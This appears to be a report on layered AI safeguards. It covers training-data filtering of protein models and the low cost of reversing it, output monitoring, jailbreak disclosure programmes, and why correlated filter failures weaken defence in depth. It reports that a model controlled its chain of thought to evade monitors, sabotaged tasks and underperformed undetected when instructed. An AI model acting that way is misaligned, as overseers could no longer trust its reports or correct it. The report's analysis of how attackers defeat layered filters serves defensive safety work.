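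In one test, models predicted how mutations affect a protein and were scored on the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, where 1 is perfect. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. The filter therefore mainly limited performance on viral proteins, and it limited large models more than small ones.

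The effect varied between virus families, however. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the drop in the largest model. The score on the influenza family fell by only 0.018, so a developer worried mainly about influenza would have gained almost nothing on this test.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table gives the cost of restoring the filtered models' ability to fill in missing parts of viral proteins, assuming a suitable processor costs $4 an hour.

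| Parameters | Cost of restoring the lost ability |
|---|---|
| 8 million or 35 million | Less than 15 cents |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Maiwald and colleagues think the rising cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If the cost rose only in proportion to model size from here on, it would be about $5,000 to $8,000 for a model a hundred times larger. That would deter some individuals but no government or well-funded group.

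These figures don't cover finding the data, because most viral protein sequences are public. An attacker therefore doesn't face the main obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues expected for language models. But removing the data on one family of viruses had little effect on the models' ability with others, which suggests the models couldn't easily infer the missing family from related ones. Restricting access to data on a few dangerous families might therefore help without holding back much other research.

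Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and measured its ability with viral proteins, not its ability to cause harm. AISI describes the filtering as effective and selective, but says it may not withstand fine-tuning.

### Abilities that defenders need

A model that never learned virology can't help anyone with it, even a vaccine researcher for whom an output filter could make an exception. Cybersecurity is an even harder case because, as Anthropic notes, professional security testing differs from crime in who does it and with whose permission, and a filter on training documents can't take either into account. A document that explains how to exploit a flaw may also be what an engineer needs to fix that flaw.

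Even with an output filter, Anthropic blocks some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as getting past antivirus software, because it judges that they help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic can change which techniques it blocks by changing the classifier, while restoring knowledge that a data filter removed takes more training.

Two proposals would let a developer remove an ability from the public model and still offer it to approved users. In one, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the removed knowledge in a database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. This would rely on the filtered models' ability to use information they are given.

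Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to train a model so that its dangerous knowledge is concentrated in a small part of its weights. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in the version for approved users. If this worked reliably on leading models, Fable and Mythos could differ in their knowledge as well as their filters, and a jailbreak of Fable would no longer expose everything Mythos can do. Researchers have so far tried the method on models with up to 5 billion parameters.

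### How long intruders stay unnoticed

As companies came to rely less on the firewall, they planned for intruders who had already got in. Their security staff look for signs of a break-in, isolate the affected machines and revoke stolen passwords. They measure their speed by dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery.

Kutscher reports that the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage and North Korean workers using false names, it was 122 days. In 52% of cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself, up from 43% the year before. In the rest, it learned from an outside party, which could be the attackers demanding a ransom. These medians leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet, so they probably make detection look faster than it is.

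One criminal group often breaks into a network and then passes the access to another, which may extort money from the victim. The median time before this transfer fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Kutscher therefore advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent.

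### Reviewing traffic after the answer

The provider of a closed model has an advantage over most network defenders because every request passes through its systems. It can review conversations after users have received the answers, which is called offline monitoring. This review can use slower methods than a filter and compare many conversations, and a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Anthropic uses offline monitoring alongside its classifiers and keeps records for 30 days partly for this purpose.

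OpenAI monitors all outside customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools for misaligned behaviour by the model, such as actions beyond its permissions. The monitoring isn't primarily meant to check what customers are trying to do. OpenAI says it takes significant computing power, and didn't announce the same monitoring for answers written without tools. In a post before the release, OpenAI also described monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised, rather than only recording it for later review.

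In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also harder to monitor, because it is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded in sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. Still, fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model has become better at avoiding them.

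A provider can close a customer's account if it finds misuse. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a repost of an OpenAI article, explains that OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

The provider can also retrain its classifier on the attack. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. But the provider first needs those examples, and its own monitoring may have missed them.

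### Bounties and disclosure

Software companies learn about many flaws from outsiders. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a few months to fix it, and may then publish. The CERT Coordination Center, whose advisories Bellovin counted in 1999, has arranged such disclosures between researchers and companies since 1988.

In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC considered how far this practice suits AI safeguards, in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. Professional Security reports that they set out principles for disclosure programmes and for bounty programmes, which pay for successful attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they want developers to define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports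 easy to track and reproduce. They also warn that sorting the reports can take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

They left several questions open. One was how to judge severity, which Anthropic has since tried to answer for cyberattacks with a draft scale. Another was how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models. A flaw in one company's program often affects only that program, but a jailbreak may work on competitors' models too.

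Barton-Cooper and Gleave think current programmes handle jailbreak reports badly. In August 2026 they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies' bounty programmes for biological and similar weapons require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and it isn't clear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

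Smaller companies are often no better prepared. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because anyone can use a jailbreak that becomes public before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the agreements still apply after the fix. They prefer the terms of Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5, which lets researchers tell other affected companies and publish once the timing is agreed. The programme requires no non-disclosure agreement, but it pays nothing.

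Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent organisation, modelled on the CERT centre, that would alert every affected company to a weakness at once and publish how long each took to repair it. Both have an interest in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But outsiders would need data like these repair times to judge whether providers are getting faster.

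### What late detection can still stop

A company can revoke a stolen password, but an AI provider that closes an account can't take back the answers the user already has or stop the user from passing them on. The value of late detection therefore depends on how much the attacker still needs from the model.

Suppose an attack requires n answers, one after another. After each answer, the provider has an independent 5% chance of detecting the misuse and cutting off the attacker before the next one. Detection after the last answer comes too late, so the chance that the attacker gets everything is

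0.95^(n − 1).

| Answers needed | Chance that the attacker gets them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 20 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

The same monitoring is useless against an attacker who needs one answer but very effective against one who needs a hundred. In practice, a disguise that gets past a monitor once may keep working, and an attacker can continue from a new account, so the attacker's chances in the lower rows should be higher.

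A long cyberattack is the most favourable case for the provider. The agent has to find a way in, spread through the network and locate the data, so cutting it off halfway may prevent most of the damage. But it can take many steps in a few minutes, so a review the next morning may be too late. Even a fast halt system like OpenAI's helps only after somebody or something has noticed the attack.

In biology, one answer may give a capable person the only information they lacked. They would still have to do the laboratory work, which could give the police time to act on a warning. But the provider would have to know who the user was, and it would have no control over what happened next.

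Late detection doesn't help if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, but the effect of filtering the training data remains in every copy until somebody reverses it by fine-tuning. For the largest protein model, that fine-tuning took less than a day on one processor.

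## Whether several layers are safer than one

An AI company can filter a model's training data, train the model to refuse, check its answers and review conversations afterwards. Combining such safeguards is the usual response to the objection that no single one is perfect. Anthropic calls this defence in depth, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have endorsed the same principle, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* by Dung and Mai (2025). The combination helps less if the layers miss the same attacks.

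### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past all n layers, and that layer i misses a share pᵢ of attacks. If the layers fail independently, so that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all of them fail is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 3% of attacks use a disguise that defeats all three layers. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss a share q of the other 97%, where

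0.03 + 0.97 × q = 0.10.

This gives q ≈ 0.072, and the chance that all three layers fail becomes

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072³ ≈ 0.030.

About 3.0% of attacks now get through, roughly thirty times as many as before. A developer who tested each layer separately would not notice the increase, because each layer still misses 10%. To detect it, the developer would have to run the same attacks against all the layers and count how many got past every one. Adding more layers with the same weakness can't bring the total below 3%.

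Dung and Mai compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, so the single technique is ten times safer.

Engineers in other fields have long known that a single cause can disable several safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes an accident in which a bomb with four safety mechanisms fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up disabled two more, which left only one.

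The formula also treats attacks as random, but a real attacker learns from each attempt. Suppose one technique in ten defeats each layer, and the attacker can combine techniques. If the attacker learns only whether the whole attack worked, finding a combination that defeats three independent layers takes about 1,000 tries on average. If the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, they can work on one layer at a time and need only about 30. A company can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request.

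### Weaknesses that AI safeguards share

Developers often build a classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model, which may be closely related to the model the classifier protects. In Anthropic's January 2026 design, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. If both models learned too little about a new danger, Sonnet may fail to refuse a request about it and the classifier may fail to block the answer.

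Filters can also share training examples. If a developer generates the examples for two classifiers from one constitution, and the constitution omits a topic, neither classifier learns about that topic. A cipher that one text classifier can't decode may well get past a second. But a firewall rule that limits which addresses an agent may contact would still work, because it doesn't need to read the message.

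*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines this problem in software companies that use similar AI models to write code, defend it and test it. If the models share a blind spot, the first may write a flaw that the second overlooks and the third never tests for. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If this also applies to safety classifiers, buying a second filter from another company may add less protection than it seems.

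Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques for making models safe through training and design against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, which they consider a promising addition because it works so differently from the seven techniques.

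One of the seven conditions is that developers can't or won't accept the "safety tax", the money or performance lost to a safeguard. This can defeat technically unrelated layers, since a company losing customers to a faster competitor may cut back several safeguards at once.

Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail in different ways, even over more reliable ones. Suppose a company's first layer misses 10% of attacks. If it adds a second layer that misses 5%, all of which the first layer also misses, then 5% of attacks still get through. If it instead adds a layer that misses 20% independently of the first, only 2% get through (10% × 20%).

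### Tests of combined filters

Anthropic has measured the extent to which some of its filters make the same mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares three filters on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activations, and the other two are external classifiers that read the text. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other.

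Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two external classifiers brought only a modest improvement. This is good evidence that a second layer helps more when it examines something different. The probe had even learned from the same kind of examples as the external classifiers, with labels from another Anthropic classifier.

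The errors were less correlated but still not independent. The testers had also made their attempts against other systems, so nobody was trying to defeat this particular pair. An attacker who knew about both parts might find a disguise that works on both.

The way a developer connects two filters matters too. In Anthropic's final design, the external classifier sees only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attack that fools the probe never reaches the classifier. In a simple arrangement of this kind, if each stage independently missed 10% of attacks, the two together would miss

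1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

That is worse than either stage alone, because the second stage isn't a backup for attacks that the first stage misses. This is another reason to make the first stage very sensitive. If it missed only 1% of attacks, the two stages together would miss about 11%.

Tests of complete systems give another reason not to multiply the layers' failure rates together. A universal jailbreak has to get past every layer that could stop the answer, and the UK AI Security Institute found one for every system it examined, though some systems took much longer to break.

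### What zero trust has delivered

Organisations that adopt zero trust also replace one main barrier with many checks, so their experience is relevant here. But there is much more evidence about whether organisations have adopted zero trust than about whether it has prevented breaches.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 22 civilian agencies in *Cybersecurity* (November 2026). In August 2026, almost two years after the White House's deadline for its zero trust goals, nearly all of them had plans for zero trust, but only five had addressed all the federal guidance GAO checked. The agencies said limited staff and money were among the reasons.

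FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) reports that 13 agencies had fully documented how far zero trust had progressed on their most important systems, six had partly done so, and three had not. The headline overstates the audit, which examined planning and did not establish that five agencies had finished adopting zero trust. GAO says the other 17 are at higher risk of cyberattacks, but it did not compare agencies' breach rates.

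The most widely advertised estimate of zero trust's benefits comes from Zscaler, which sells zero trust products and commissioned the research from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. *How Much Cyber Loss Can Be Prevented By Using Zero Trust Solutions?* (2025) reports that zero trust could have prevented up to 31% of past incidents. The researchers searched descriptions of incidents from 2017 to 2023 for keywords associated with attacks that zero trust should stop. The 31% comes from the looser of two sets of keywords. The researchers judged 23% of incidents not preventable and could not classify 46% for lack of detail.

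This method assumes that zero trust works as intended and estimates how often it would have been relevant. It doesn't compare companies with and without zero trust. Zscaler's *Zero Trust is Reshaping Cyber Insurance by Reducing Risk* nevertheless converts the figure into $465 billion of avoided damage a year. That is 31% of an estimated $1.5 trillion in worldwide losses, so the calculation also assumes that the preventable incidents were as costly as the rest.

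Insurers' claims are better evidence because they record actual losses. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* covers the insurer's claims for ransomware, which typically encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Among those with a known entry point, the share that began with a VPN rose from 38% in 2023 to 73% in 2025. In an earlier analysis of 2024 claims, At-Bay found that businesses running their own VPN equipment were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. This supports the decision to stop relying on such equipment, but businesses that have already replaced it may also be better run in other ways.

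The same claims show how a second layer can fail. In 2025 a gang called Akira caused more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims, mostly by attacking companies with SonicWall equipment, which many businesses use for remote access. About 60% of its victims had leading software for detecting attacks on individual computers. Two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends, when many companies had nobody watching for alarms. The only victims who avoided full encryption had specialists monitoring the software around the clock.

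At-Bay sells such monitoring. Its figures also can't show how often the software failed, because companies whose software stopped Akira might never have filed a claim and so are largely missing from the data.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 field studies of security measures, 11 of them from industry. Reducing the number of exposed services and fixing flaws quickly had the strongest links to fewer incidents. The paper ranks some components of zero trust, but not zero trust itself. In one study by Marsh of 11 measures, restricting powerful accounts, a form of least privilege, had the second-strongest link to fewer insurance claims.

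Requiring a second proof of identity showed the weakest correlation in that study, even though Microsoft had found that it reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%. The review suggests that companies may lose much of the benefit by introducing it inconsistently. An intruder needs only one account without it. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) similarly found that each 25% increase in the share of computers with attack-detection software went with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach.

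Most of these results are correlations, and careful companies tend to do many things well at once. The results support several parts of zero trust, but they don't show how much safer an organisation becomes by adopting the whole design.

### What each extra layer costs

If any layer can block a request, their false positives add up. With n independent filters that each wrongly block a share f of harmless requests, the share that at least one blocks is

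1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Three filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests would together block about 3% of them. The developer can reduce this by requiring several filters to agree before blocking anything, but then more attacks get through. The table assumes independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly block 1% of harmless requests.

| Rule for blocking | Attacks that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
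|---|---|---|
| One filter decides alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three filters to agree improves on a single filter in both columns, but this again depends on the filters making errors independently. If all three always made the same mistakes, every rule would give the results in the first row.

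Checks also take time. If three checks run one after another and each takes 0.2 seconds, a chatbot user may not notice, but an agent that makes 200 tool calls will take two minutes longer. Running the checks at the same time reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

Complexity is harder to measure. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites an IBM study in which system complexity was the factor most strongly associated with higher incident costs. Nextgov's *GAO Highlights Interoperability Challenges With Zero Trust* (2022) reports GAO's warning that the products an agency needs for zero trust don't always work together. GAO also warned that agencies would have to adapt tools built for the edge of the network, and that tailoring automated threat detection to each organisation could take a long time. An AI company that adds a filter likewise has to connect it correctly to the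 rest of its system.

The people responsible for one layer may also take less care because the others exist. Some participants in the 1994 internet workshop had the same worry about firewalls. If three independent layers each went from missing 10% of attacks to missing 30%, the share that got past all three would rise from 0.1% to 2.7%.

### The case for one excellent filter

Given these costs, a developer might do better to focus on one filter for a narrow topic. A filter that misses 1% of attacks is worse than three independent layers that each miss 10%, since together they miss only 0.1%. But if the layers share the 3% common weakness, they miss about three times as many attacks as the single filter. The single filter is better whenever the common weakness affects more than about 0.9% of attacks.

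Anthropic's tests give this view some support. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the single exchange classifier resisted attacks better than the separate input and output classifiers. Testers found four attacks on the pair that got all the dangerous questions answered in enough detail to count as harmful. These attacks took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found only one such attack on the single classifier, after 100 hours.

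The numbers are small, and the two designs protected different Claude models, although the researchers doubt this affected the comparison much. The single classifier also read the question and the answer together, so the result supports giving a filter more information rather than using fewer filters. The researchers note that a developer could still add a separate output classifier behind the single classifier.

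An excellent filter is easier to build for a narrow topic such as nerve agents, where the developer can describe the harm precisely. But Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough when a failure could be catastrophic. If the filter misses 1% of attacks, an independent layer that catches half of those would reduce the share that gets through to 0.5%. A second classifier trained on the same examples as the first might catch almost none of the attacks the first one missed.
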